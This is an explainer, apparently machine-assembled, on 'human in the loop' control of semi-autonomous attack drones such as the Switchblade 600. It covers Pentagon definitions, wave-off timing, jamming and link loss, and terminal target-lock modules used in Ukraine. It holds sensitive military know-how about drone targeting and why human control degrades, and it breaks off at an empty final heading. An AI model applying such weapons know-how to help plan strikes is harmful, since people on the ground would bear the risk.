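# Human-in-the-loop targeting with semi-autonomous drones: how operators select targets from live video, and whether they can control the strike

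## What does "human in the loop" mean for an attack drone?

A semi-autonomous attack drone is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and flies itself but leaves the choice of target to a person. Many of these drones are loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that can circle over an area before diving into a target. In a typical strike, a soldier launches the drone from a tube and watches video from its camera as it follows a route the soldier plotted on a map. When the soldier sees what they judge to be an enemy vehicle, they mark it on the screen and command the attack. The onboard computer then tracks the vehicle and steers towards it until the warhead explodes. If a closer view shows that the vehicle is a school bus, the soldier may still be able to call off the attack.

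Armies and manufacturers say an attack drone has a "human in the loop" when it cannot attack a target until an operator has selected or approved it. The operator may not fly the aircraft. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* quotes Steve Gitlin, marketing chief of the American drone maker AeroVironment, who said in 2020 that the operator of the company's Switchblade is "simply indicating what he wants to look at" while the computer does the flying. How much of the strike the operator controls therefore depends on which tasks are automated.

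### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the sequence of actions that ends in an attack the "kill chain", and machines have long done some of the work in it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, traces American weapons with autonomous functions back to a 1943 torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. A drone strike has roughly nine steps, and the division of work between person and machine varies by weapon. On a first-person-view (FPV) drone flown by hand, a pilot looking through the nose camera does nearly everything.

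| Step | What it involves | Hand-flown FPV drone | Semi-autonomous loitering munition | Weapon that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Bringing a sensor over the area | Pilot | Aircraft flies the route; operator points the camera | Weapon, inside limits that people set before launch |
| Detect | Noticing an object | Pilot | Operator, sometimes with prompts from software | Weapon |
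| Identify | Working out what the object is, and whose | Pilot | Operator, sometimes with a label from software | Weapon, by matching sensor data to a stored list |
| Select | Singling out this object for attack | Pilot | Operator | Weapon |
| Approve | Giving permission to attack it | Pilot or commander | Operator or commander | Nobody, for the particular target |
| Track | Keeping it in view as it moves | Pilot | Software | Weapon |
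| Dive | Steering to impact | Pilot | Software | Weapon |
| Abort | Breaking off the attack | Pilot, while the radio link works | Operator, while the radio link works | Nobody, unless the design includes a supervisor |
| Assess | Checking what the strike did | People, usually through another camera | People, usually through another camera | People, usually through another camera |

Individual weapons depart from this pattern. The soldier who finds the target often also has the authority to attack it, which makes selecting and approving a single act. They are separate steps when a commander has to give permission or when software proposes the target. Assessing the strike always requires a second camera because the warhead destroys the drone's own.

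### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon completes a step and goes no further until someone acts. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself unless the person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, it needs nobody after activation.

The standard examples of a human on the loop come from air defence. The American Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis combat system have automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle target by target. CNAS notes that crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, had no human supervisor. It lay anchored to the seabed, ignored surface ships, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it heard one. People decided where to lay the mine and when to switch it on, but not which submarine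 it would attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons. The match is approximate, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. One reason is that an operator's position can change during a strike, though people usually describe the whole strike by its first stage. The drone in the opening example waits for its operator's command to attack, so the operator starts in the loop. Once the dive begins, the drone carries on unless the operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. If the radio link then drops, the operator is out of the loop.

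Official usage has also varied. Before the Pentagon updated its autonomy policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* observed that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The phrase has since appeared in unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. Requiring a human to initiate an action is stricter than requiring a human to approve it, so an operator who approves a target that a computer found would meet the usual definition but might not meet this one.

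### What "selected by an operator" means

The most widely used definition of the weapons in the middle column comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on the subject. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups that have ...". An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator" from this second definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The change made little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

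The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons almost entirely by whether an operator selects the targets. It lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. A designer could automate most of the tasks in the table's middle column without changing the weapon's category, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. Hand-flown FPV drones probably fall outside these categories, because the directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually.

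The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The group has to be a particular one, such as a certain formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, rather than a type of target. An operator who points at three tanks on a road has selected them, but if the operator sends a drone to attack any tank of a given model, the drone selects the target.

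The directive's definitions are hard to apply to some groups of targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks in any useful sense, and the directive does not resolve this. A 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days; the definitions given here are from 2023.

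The words "is intended to" make the category depend on both how an army means to use a weapon and what the weapon can do. The directive counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though their seekers find the target after launch. Crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on, but the missile can still strike something that nobody chose.

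CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether the target is chosen before or after activation. A person selects the target and then activates a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. This test works well for a missile. But an operator may launch a loitering munition with no target in mind and find one ten minutes later, so the test fits only if "activation" means the command to attack, not the launch.

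### Selecting a target and approving one

"Human in the loop" describes two different jobs. In the first, the operator searches the video, finds an object, decides what it is and marks it. In the second, software searches the video, draws a box around an object, perhaps labelled "tank", and prompts the operator for a yes-or-no decision.

The second arrangement is common, at least in the marketing. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a survey of 24 such weapons, found that manufacturers present most of them as needing a person to authorise strikes on targets the system has designated. But the labels can be loose. The American company Anduril has advertised its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, with an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, however, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once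 an Altius has found a potential target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. Whether the Altius counts as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon would depend on its operating rules.

American policy allows an operator either to select targets or to approve ones that software has flagged, so long as the operator keeps the decision. The two jobs lead to different mistakes. An operator who selects can overlook a target or misread a blurred shape, but has at least formed a view of the scene before deciding. An operator who approves starts with the software's label and, if it is wrong, has to notice the error, usually from the same video and after less time looking at it. The operator may also never notice what the software failed to flag, including people standing near the target. Approval can still be a real decision if the operator has the time and information to refuse.

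### From the Harpy to the Switchblade

The earliest loitering munitions relied little on operators. Surface-to-air missiles had cost the United States more than 200 aircraft in Vietnam alone, and engineers in the 1980s wanted a weapon that could hunt the missile batteries without risking a pilot. The best known of these weapons, Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, homes in on enemy radar emissions and is designed to attack the radars without a person approving each target. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with HARM, an American anti-radar missile. HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and impact, so whoever fires it needs a fairly good idea of where the radar is. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and fly more than 300 miles.

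Radars are suitable targets for this kind of weapon because their transmissions reveal their location. According to Just Security, the Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States tried to extend the idea to vehicles with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was to search an area of 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Tests succeeded, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it, because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A data link to a human controller could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

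The Switchblade, which has that link, began as a camera drone. In 2004 the US Army asked AeroVironment for one that mortar crews could fire from the barrel to see what their shells had hit. Nothing came of that programme, but it left the company with a tube-launched drone that sent back live video. AeroVironment proposed an armed version to Air Force special operations, which funded it in 2006, and the Army placed its own order in 2010. The first Army deployments followed in 2012, Popular Science reports. In Afghanistan's mountains, an ambush could be over before air support arrived, so the Army had good reason to want a missile that fit in a backpack and could show what was behind a ridge. The smaller model, the Switchblade 300, weighs 5.5 pounds, flies for about 15 minutes and carries a charge meant for use against people and unprotected weapons. The larger Switchblade 600 carries an anti-armour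 warhead.

Because of this history, writers use the term "loitering munition" inconsistently. Brookings follows the military analyst Paul Scharre in defining loitering munitions as fully autonomous weapons that search, decide and attack with no chance for anyone to intervene. That definition fits the Harpy but not the Switchblade, whose operator watches the video and picks the target. Most current writers use the term for both.

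### Three doubts about the operator's control

An operator who sees live video and can order an attack may still lack control over it. When the United States sent Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, Arthur Holland Michel, a scholar of military drones, suggested setting aside arguments about definitions. He proposed asking whether operators know enough about the situation to decide on force, and whether the weapon lets them take precautions. Bode and Watts worry that automation in targeting may already make human control "more nominal than meaningful".

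The operator may not see enough to identify a target correctly, since they are looking through a small moving camera and are often in a hurry. People misidentify targets even with better equipment. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. CNAS takes this as a reason to want better software, but it is also a reason not to assume that a human decision is correct.

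It also matters whether the operator judges independently, especially when software proposes a target and the operator approves it, because a second opinion that merely repeats the first adds little.

The last question is whether the operator can still intervene once the drone has begun its dive. Makers of loitering munitions advertise a wave-off, a command to break off the attack if a civilian walks into view or the target turns out to be something else. A wave-off requires a working radio link, enough time to react, and an operator who, in the middle of a battle, is in Popular Science's words "able and willing to watch the missile's own video feed until it ends".

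## How does an operator select a target with a Switchblade 600?

The operator of a Switchblade 600 uses a touch-screen tablet to plot the route, watch the video, tap the target and, if something looks wrong, call off the attack. AeroVironment announced the weapon in October 2020 and unveiled a successor, the Block 2, in October 2025. A company representative said at the unveiling that a few militaries already had the Block 2 in service, according to Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025).

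The main published figures come from two AeroVironment datasheets, *Switchblade 600* (2025) for the original and *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) for its successor.

| | Original Switchblade 600 | Switchblade 600 Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range with one controller | 60 km or more | 60 km or more |
| Range with a handover to a second controller | 90 km or more | 100 km or more |
| Endurance | 40 minutes or more | 50 minutes or more |
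| Loiter speed | 113 km/h | 113 km/h |
| Sprint speed | 185 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Weight in its launch tube | 29.5 kg | 30.8 kg |

AeroVironment's undated web pages differ from these figures. *Switchblade 600* lists a baseline range of 40 km and a top speed of at least 160 km/h for the original model. *Switchblade 600 Block 2* lists a range of at least 110 km for the newer model but doesn't state whether that requires a handover.

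The operator's search time depends mostly on how far the drone has to fly first, because travel and search use the same battery. At loiter speed, a 60 km flight takes about 32 minutes, which leaves about 8 minutes over the target area for the original model and 18 for the Block 2. A 40 km flight leaves about 19 and 29 minutes, respectively. A 100 km flight takes 53 minutes, roughly the Block 2's whole endurance. When AeroVironment (2020) announced the original model, it claimed that the drone could fly up to 80 km and then circle several times to confirm the target. At loiter speed, that flight alone would take 42 minutes, leaving the operator little time to circle.

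### Launch, flight and search

The maker says a crew can set up and launch the drone in under ten minutes from the ground, a vehicle or a ship. Soldiers of the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division described the crew's work in *Novel System Expected To Enhance Long-Range Fires Space*, an article published by AFCEA, a military communications association. One team presses the button that releases the drone from its tube, and another controls it in flight. The controllers watch live video, read off ten-digit grid references, which locate a point to the nearest metre, and set target points that they can change during the flight until the attack begins. The drone can follow the plotted route by itself, or the operator can fly it manually.

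For distant targets, a second crew can take over partway through the flight, which AeroVironment calls a "forward pass." The drone flies to a point where both controllers can reach it by radio, and the second operator takes control. The cavalry crews showed that the procedure worked with the controllers about 20 feet apart, but they did not test it over a realistic distance. The person who selects the target may not be the person who planned the mission, so the first crew would also have to pass on what it knew about nearby friendly troops and civilians.

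AeroVironment says the drone operates about 200 metres above the ground. When it reaches the target area, the operator searches with its day and infrared cameras, which sit on a mount that turns on two axes. The infrared cameras pick up heat, so a running engine can stand out at night. Captain Jeffrey Weller, a troop commander in the division, told AFCEA that software helps by detecting infrared contrasts, but a human confirms the target and orders the strike.

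The operator has to work out what an object is, whose it is and who is near it, from video that may not show enough detail to answer all three questions. Waiting has little downside at this stage, because another orbit uses only battery power and may resolve a doubt by showing the object from the other side.

### Marking the target and arming the warhead

AeroVironment calls the next step "Tap-to-Target". The operator touches an object on the screen, and the drone steers by the image of that object. Brian Young, the company's vice-president for loitering munitions, said the Switchblade "uses the pixels on that target" to guide itself in (Osborn, 2025, *The Switchblade drone expands its battlefield reach*). It needs no GPS signal for this.

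The software steers toward the object the operator taps and needs no information about why the operator chose it. If the operator has mistaken a tractor for a tank, an accurate tracker will deliver the warhead to the tractor. AeroVironment's descriptions don't specify whether the tap also starts the attack or the operator gives a separate command. A separate command would give the operator a chance to correct a mistaken tap before the dive.

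According to AeroVironment, the operator must also arm the warhead before it can explode. The company stated in a 2020 announcement that "a required man-in-the-loop arming sequence provides positive target confirmation" on its Switchblades. By that account, the drone will not attack if its operator does nothing. But the announcement does not describe the steps or specify whether the operator has to answer a prompt about the target, whether a second person has to agree, or whether the operator can disarm the warhead again.

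Those details determine how well the arming sequence prevents mistakes. If the operator presses a second button while looking at the same picture, the sequence guards against an accidental press but does little to catch a misidentified target. If someone else must also look at the video, the sequence might catch that error. An arming step alone therefore can't establish "positive target confirmation", because an operator can confirm the wrong target.

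The timing of the arming is also uncertain. *1st Cavalry Division conducts first Switchblade 600 live fire at Fort Hood*, a story from DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists arming among the tasks soldiers learned, between setting up the drone and programming it. Some of the arming may therefore take place before launch, when the operator has no target in view. The Block 2 datasheet lists the wave-off feature but not the arming sequence, possibly for lack of space. The omission is not evidence that AeroVironment removed the safeguard.

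### How long the dive lasts

At the Block 2's sprint speed of 185 km/h, a dive begun 2 km from the target would last about 39 seconds, and one begun at 1 km about 19 seconds. These are estimates, because AeroVironment does not state the usual distance or speed of a dive. A steep dive might be faster. At loiter speed, a dive from 2 km would take 64 seconds.

The table applies the sprint speed to several distances and adds how far a pedestrian or a car could travel in the time remaining.

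| Distance to target | Time to impact | Person walking at 5 km/h covers | Car driving at 50 km/h covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 39 seconds | 54 m | 540 m |
| 1 km | 19 seconds | 27 m | 270 m |
| 500 m | 10 seconds | 14 m | 135 m |
| 250 m | 5 seconds | 7 m | 68 m |

During the 39-second dive, the target grows on the screen, and the operator may see that what looked like a gun barrel is a pipe, or that passengers are getting out of a truck. The scene can also change, so even a careful check before the dive can be out of date when the warhead explodes. Someone 50 metres from the target when the dive begins could walk up to it before impact, and a car could arrive from half a kilometre away.

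As the Switchblade approaches the target, the width of ground its camera covers shrinks in proportion to the distance, unless the camera zooms out. A picture that covers 200 metres of ground from 2 km away covers only 25 metres from 250 metres away. The operator sees the target in more detail but less of the area around it, so a person approaching from the side may not enter the picture until the last seconds before impact.

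The operator cannot use all the time in the table either. They have to notice the problem, understand it, decide to call off the strike, and touch the screen. Then the command has to reach the drone, and the drone has to turn away. If all of this takes five seconds, the operator could do nothing about anything that first appeared within the last 250 metres or so, and a dive from 1 km would leave about 14 seconds for useful watching. Any delay in the video would shorten that further.

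### Waving off and trying again

AeroVironment advertises the wave-off as a way to respond when something unexpected happens late in an attack. According to its 2020 announcement, the operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack the same target or a different one, several times if necessary. The company calls this second attempt a "recommit", and the datasheets for both versions list the feature.

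"Within seconds" is imprecise. At 185 km/h, the munition is about 100 metres from the target two seconds before impact and more than 500 metres away ten seconds before. An operator who can still wave off at 100 metres can respond to most of what the closer view reveals, which is not possible if the option ends at 500 metres. AeroVironment's datasheets do not give a minimum wave-off distance. The Army's description is even less precise: Air University's *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live-Fire Exercise* states only that operators can wave off a strike "mid-flight" if conditions change.

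The ability to recommit after a wave-off may matter as much as the wave-off itself. If calling off an attack meant losing the drone, an operator with a slight doubt would have a reason to let the dive continue. When the drone can climb away and circle, the operator loses a few minutes of battery life and perhaps the element of surprise. This advantage shrinks on long flights. An original Switchblade 600 that has flown 60 km has about eight minutes left to search, attack and try again, so a wave-off late in that period could still waste the drone.

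### What the Block 2's target recognition changes

With the original model, the operator was largely responsible for finding the target. The Block 2 has a faster onboard computer and automatic target recognition, so its software may now flag an object before the operator notices it. AeroVironment's datasheet lists objects the software can detect and classify, including vehicles, aircraft and ships, and the company's website adds people.

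Those categories alone are not enough for the operator to decide whether to attack. An army truck and a farmer's truck are both vehicles, and "personnel" could include soldiers, medics and civilians. Unless the software sorts objects more finely than these lists suggest, the operator still has to work out who a truck belongs to.

The software could still improve the decision. An operator with eight minutes over the target area might spend seven of them finding a vehicle and one examining it. If software found it in the first minute, they could spend the rest watching who came and went. But AeroVironment presents the feature mainly as a way to attack sooner, promising "faster detection, identification, and engagement of threats" in *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026). Operators' training and orders will determine whether they use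 the saved time to look longer or to attack earlier.

It is less clear how much of the choice the software will eventually make. On its website, AeroVironment uses both "automatic target recognition" and "aided target recognition" for the Block 2, and "aided" implies that a person makes the decision. The same page describes electronics that enable the munition to "detect, classify, and engage" targets. In his interview with Osborn, Young said a human currently identifies and selects the target. He then described processors that could recognise targets in an area where the user expects them and "do the endgame targeting for you".

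Young's remarks could mean that the software would propose a target and steer the drone to it once the operator agreed, which would keep the weapon semi-autonomous, or that the drone would pick a target itself, which would make it autonomous. An army buying the Block 2 would need to know which the software permits.

### The US Army's exercises and the LASSO programme

The US Army has been trying out the Switchblade 600 under its Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance (LASSO) programme, which aims to let small infantry units find and destroy armoured vehicles without calling for artillery or aircraft. On 26 August 2025, soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment used the weapon in a live-fire exercise at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany. Army Recognition reported the exercise in *U.S. Army revolutionizes squad tactics with combat use of Switchblade 600*, although it was not combat.

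The Switchblade 600's main safeguard during the dive is an operator who keeps watching and can call off the strike. In 2020, AeroVironment's chief executive presented the drone as an alternative to older fire-and-forget missiles. The article, however, also claims that it lets troops make "fire-and-forget" attacks from cover. A crew could use it that way by looking away after the attack begins, but they would then give up the chance to call off the strike.

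Three weeks after the German exercise, the 1st Cavalry Division fired the weapon at Fort Hood in Texas. Army Times' *Armored soldiers get first live-fire work on Switchblade 600* (2025) reports that the operators had completed a five-day training course. One of them, Specialist Drake Cross, had previously flown only surveillance drones. Weller later told AFCEA that the munition hit its target every time, but he stressed that the event was controlled and presented no unexpected difficulties.

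The division then took the system to the National Training Center in California, where the crews simulated their shots. So many drones and radios there were using the same frequencies that the crews sometimes lost contact with the aircraft, which circled until contact resumed. Weller added that the Switchblade 600 cannot fly in storms and that strong wind can make it crash.

Accounts of the weapon's status conflict. Army Recognition reported in 2025 that fielding was under way, but AFCEA's article, which discusses training planned for the rest of 2026, describes the drone as still in the experimentation phase. The Army ordered more Switchblades in February 2026 for $186 million, including the Switchblade 600 Block 2 and a new version of the smaller Switchblade 300.

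The lighter Switchblade 400 may take over the 600's role in LASSO. The programme calls for a weapon that weighs less than 40 pounds and reaches about 40 km, according to Defense-Aerospace's *AeroVironment Expands Switchblade Family with 400, 300 Block 20 Upgrades*. The original Switchblade 600 weighs 65 pounds in its tube. AeroVironment designed the 400 to meet the weight limit so that one soldier could carry it, and the Army awarded the company a prototype agreement for it in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade 400 under LASSO program* (2026) reported in May that the project was at an early stage and that the Army had not disclosed its value or the number of weapons. The 400 also carries target-recognition software, so it will raise the same question of who picks the target.

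### How much independent evidence there is

Most of the claims about the operator's control come from AeroVironment, including some released through the Army. In the DVIDS story on the Fort Hood firing, for example, an AeroVironment flight operations supervisor explains that the operator uses the cameras to "identify, select and engage the target." The soldiers' accounts are more independent and more candid about failures, but they come from a few users describing exercises, not from a test designed to measure errors.

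The Pentagon's office for such tests is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) doesn't name the Switchblade or LASSO in its table of contents, its list of 173 systems under oversight or its list of the year's 28 system evaluations. The Army may have run its own tests, and a weapon can stay off the oversight list because its programme is too small. But the missing evaluation matters because DOT&E often finds problems. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge that year, it rated four effective, four partially effective and three not effective.

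The war in Ukraine could provide better evidence than any exercise, because operators there have used Switchblades under jamming and against an enemy trying to hide. Young told Osborn that the company had repeatedly updated its data links in response to feedback from the field. Osborn gives no count of Switchblade launches, hits or failures. He credits the Switchblade with a large part in destroying Russian armour and cites an Army intelligence estimate that Russia had lost 3,197 main battle tanks by July 2024, but that total covers losses to every kind of weapon. The passage he quotes credits portable air-defence missiles, anti-tank missiles, FPV drones and other fires, and does not mention the Switchblade.

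AeroVironment's datasheets and announcements, the soldiers' accounts and the trade reports give no figures for how often operators wave off an attack, wave it off too late or mark the wrong object. The hits at Fort Hood are evidence that the drone reaches the object its operator taps. But an operator on a firing range has little doubt about what the targets are, so those hits cannot show how often an operator in combat would tap the wrong object.

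## What control is left after lock-on or when the link fails?

A wave-off depends on two radio signals. The operator needs video from the drone to judge whether to call off the attack, and a command signal to the drone to call it off. If only the video fails, the operator can still call off the attack but must decide without seeing what the drone is about to hit. Crews in Ukraine often lose contact in the last seconds before impact, so engineers have built drones that can finish the attack without the operator.

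### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), jammers became standard equipment around command bunkers and artillery positions, and on costly vehicles such as tanks and rocket launchers. The link is therefore likely to be worst near the targets operators most want to hit.

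Distance also favours the jammer, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is 10,000 times stronger than the operator's. Radios can resist some jamming, for instance by hopping between frequencies, but the operator's disadvantage grows as the drone approaches the jammer.

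Terrain can break the link even without jamming. Most drones use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill or the curve of the Earth can block them. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. An operator with an antenna 2 metres off the ground could in principle reach a drone 47 km away if it flew at 100 metres, but only 15 km away if it flew at 5 metres. Trees and buildings shorten both distances. A diving drone may therefore get too low to stay in contact just before it hits. A steep dive can also interrupt a satellite link, which the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg says sometimes happens with the Hornet strike drone.

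### How target lock finishes the attack

Target lock, which works much like the Switchblade's "Tap-to-Target", lets an operator mark an object while the link still works. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards the object. The Kyiv Independent describes this "last-mile targeting" as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones.

The link must still last long enough for the operator to find and mark the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained that Russian forces had placed jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so crews had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. Another developer said that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use lock-on.

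The New York Times describes a strike in which target lock worked as intended. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot had attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but jamming stopped both attacks. A second pilot, called Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

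The Bumblebee was high above the village when the crew pointed one of its two cameras at the eastern side of a building. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa then flipped a switch that handed the flight to the software. The drone lost contact with the crew on the way down, kept correcting its course and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone streamed video of the impact. The newspaper could not confirm whether the strike had hurt any soldiers.

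Two people, not the drone, had chosen the warehouse as the target and checked its location. But once the crew lost their command link to the Bumblebee, they could no longer call off the strike, even if the second drone's video had shown a civilian walking up to the building.

A building is also easy to follow because it stays still and looks much the same throughout the dive, whereas vehicles and people move, turn and disappear behind things.

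### What the software follows

In a simple tracker, the software stores a small patch of the picture around the operator's mark. It searches each new video frame for the closest match and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. The target grows and changes shape as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the patch. If the patch starts to include the background, the software may follow the background instead of the target.

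None of this requires information about what the object is. Some systems add software trained to recognise types of object, but these also work by comparing images. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, said that such a system does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. It can match the outline of a truck without detecting that the driver has got out to surrender.

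Recognition software can also adjust the operator's mark. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters in 2025 that his guidance system had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he placed a rough mark on a car from 2 or 3 km away, he said, the system would adjust to the car during the approach. This helps when the car is alone, but if two cars are close together, the correction might determine which one the drone hits.

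Trackers have particular trouble when something blocks the view. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), a study of software for following one drone from another, found that a target could reappear in an unexpected place after the tracker's stored information about it had gone out of date. Similar-looking objects sometimes led the tracker to an "incorrect but visually plausible localization". Even with a working link, an operator might not notice this error at once, because the on-screen marker would still be on something that looked like the target.

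These failures can last longer than a dive. *Continuous Marine Tracking via Autonomous UAV Handoff* (2025) compared several trackers for environmental monitoring by drone. One, MixFormer, scored well on overall accuracy but once lost its target for 511 frames in a row, which would be about 17 seconds at the common video rate of 30 frames a second.

Newer methods do better, at least in their designers' own tests. In *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026), researchers flew a small commercial drone that had to follow one person despite obstacles and a second person nearby. Two older methods failed when the target stayed hidden, while the new one kept following the right person. But the target wore black and the other person wore red. Two soldiers in the same uniform would be harder to tell apart.

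The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years said in a May 2025 interview that they still had trouble with moving targets.

If the drone switches from the tank that the operator marked to a bus behind it, it hits a target that nobody selected. With the link down, the operator cannot correct the error and may not learn of it unless another camera captures the strike.

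Designers decide what happens when the software loses the target or the drone loses its link. The Blaze, a Latvian interceptor built to destroy other drones, blows itself up if its link breaks, according to Dnes.bg. Other weapons may lack this safeguard. Stanovych (2026) reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president claims Russian drones knocked off course over Kyiv now strike wherever they are.

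Software could also call off attacks by itself. *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a white paper from FLIR, which sells such software, criticises ordinary target lock because the drone continues its attack until it hits something or loses track of the target. FLIR proposes software that keeps checking the tracker's confidence level and breaks off when the attack no longer meets set conditions. This might have stopped the Lancet from hitting the debris pile. It would do less to protect a passer-by, because the confidence level can stay high while a child walks up to the targeted truck.

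### Overriding the dive

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company founded in 2024, makes an add-on module called Underdog that gives FPV drones target lock. The pilot flies by hand until the drone nears the target, then chooses whether to hand over the final approach. The New York Times reports that early versions could take over from 400 metres away. By summer 2025, the fifth version could do so from 2,000 metres. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units by the end of that year.

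The newspaper's reporter watched a test in western Ukraine in which an unarmed drone chased an SUV. The test pilot, Janusz, sat in a van and wore video goggles. He placed a square cursor over the SUV, and a small window showed him a stabilised close-up. When he selected "pixel lock", the word "ENGAGE" appeared, and he took his hands off the controller. The drone dived from about 65 metres and had almost reached the windscreen when Janusz took back control and steered it away.

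He then sent the drone up to more than 150 metres and locked on again. He again overrode the software at the last moment, when the drone was close enough for the SUV's radio to pick up the whine of its propellers. The driver manoeuvred for half an hour without shaking off the drone.

The test was good evidence that a pilot can override Underdog very late in a dive, closer to impact than the makers of many larger weapons promise. But Janusz had a working link throughout. Crews buy the module largely for places where the link will fail, and once it fails, the pilot can no longer override the module.

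The conditions were also easy for the tracker. The SUV drove slowly in daylight, in plain view of the drone, with no power lines or branches in the way. The SUV was the only vehicle there, so the test could not show whether the drone would stay with the right car in traffic.

Janusz also turned the drone towards his own van while he was sitting inside, and the cursor briefly showed that he could lock on to the vehicle. The software had found an object it could follow, but it had not detected that he was inside.

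### The TFL-1 and its hit rate

The Fourth Law, a company based in Kyiv, makes a competing module called the TFL-1. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, reported that the module took over for the last 500 metres of a flight. DroneXL (2026) reported that a new drone fitted with the module, the Kolibri 10 Advance, could lock on to targets from up to 1,000 metres away, including vehicles moving at 80 km/h, and finish the attack after losing all contact with its operator. DroneXL also noted that the companies had not published independent tests of their performance claims.

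Early strikes in combat succeeded less often than those in trials. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a report by the French newspaper Le Monde that all of one unit's first ten launches hit their targets, including some that the operator's radio could not reach. A pilot said that about half of the 412th Nemesis Brigade's first 20 combat strikes with the module succeeded.

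A 50% success rate is still better than many crews achieve by hand. In 2024 an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told reporters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that new pilots' hit rates could be as low as 10%, according to Kyiv Post. The think tank CSIS, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, claimed a larger gain from automating the final approach, with success rates rising from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Nemesis's 20 strikes are too few to settle the comparison. If ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

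None of these reports separates the other half by where the drones went, which matters for the question of control. A drone that crashed in an empty field and a drone that followed the wrong car would both count as misses.

### The time without a veto

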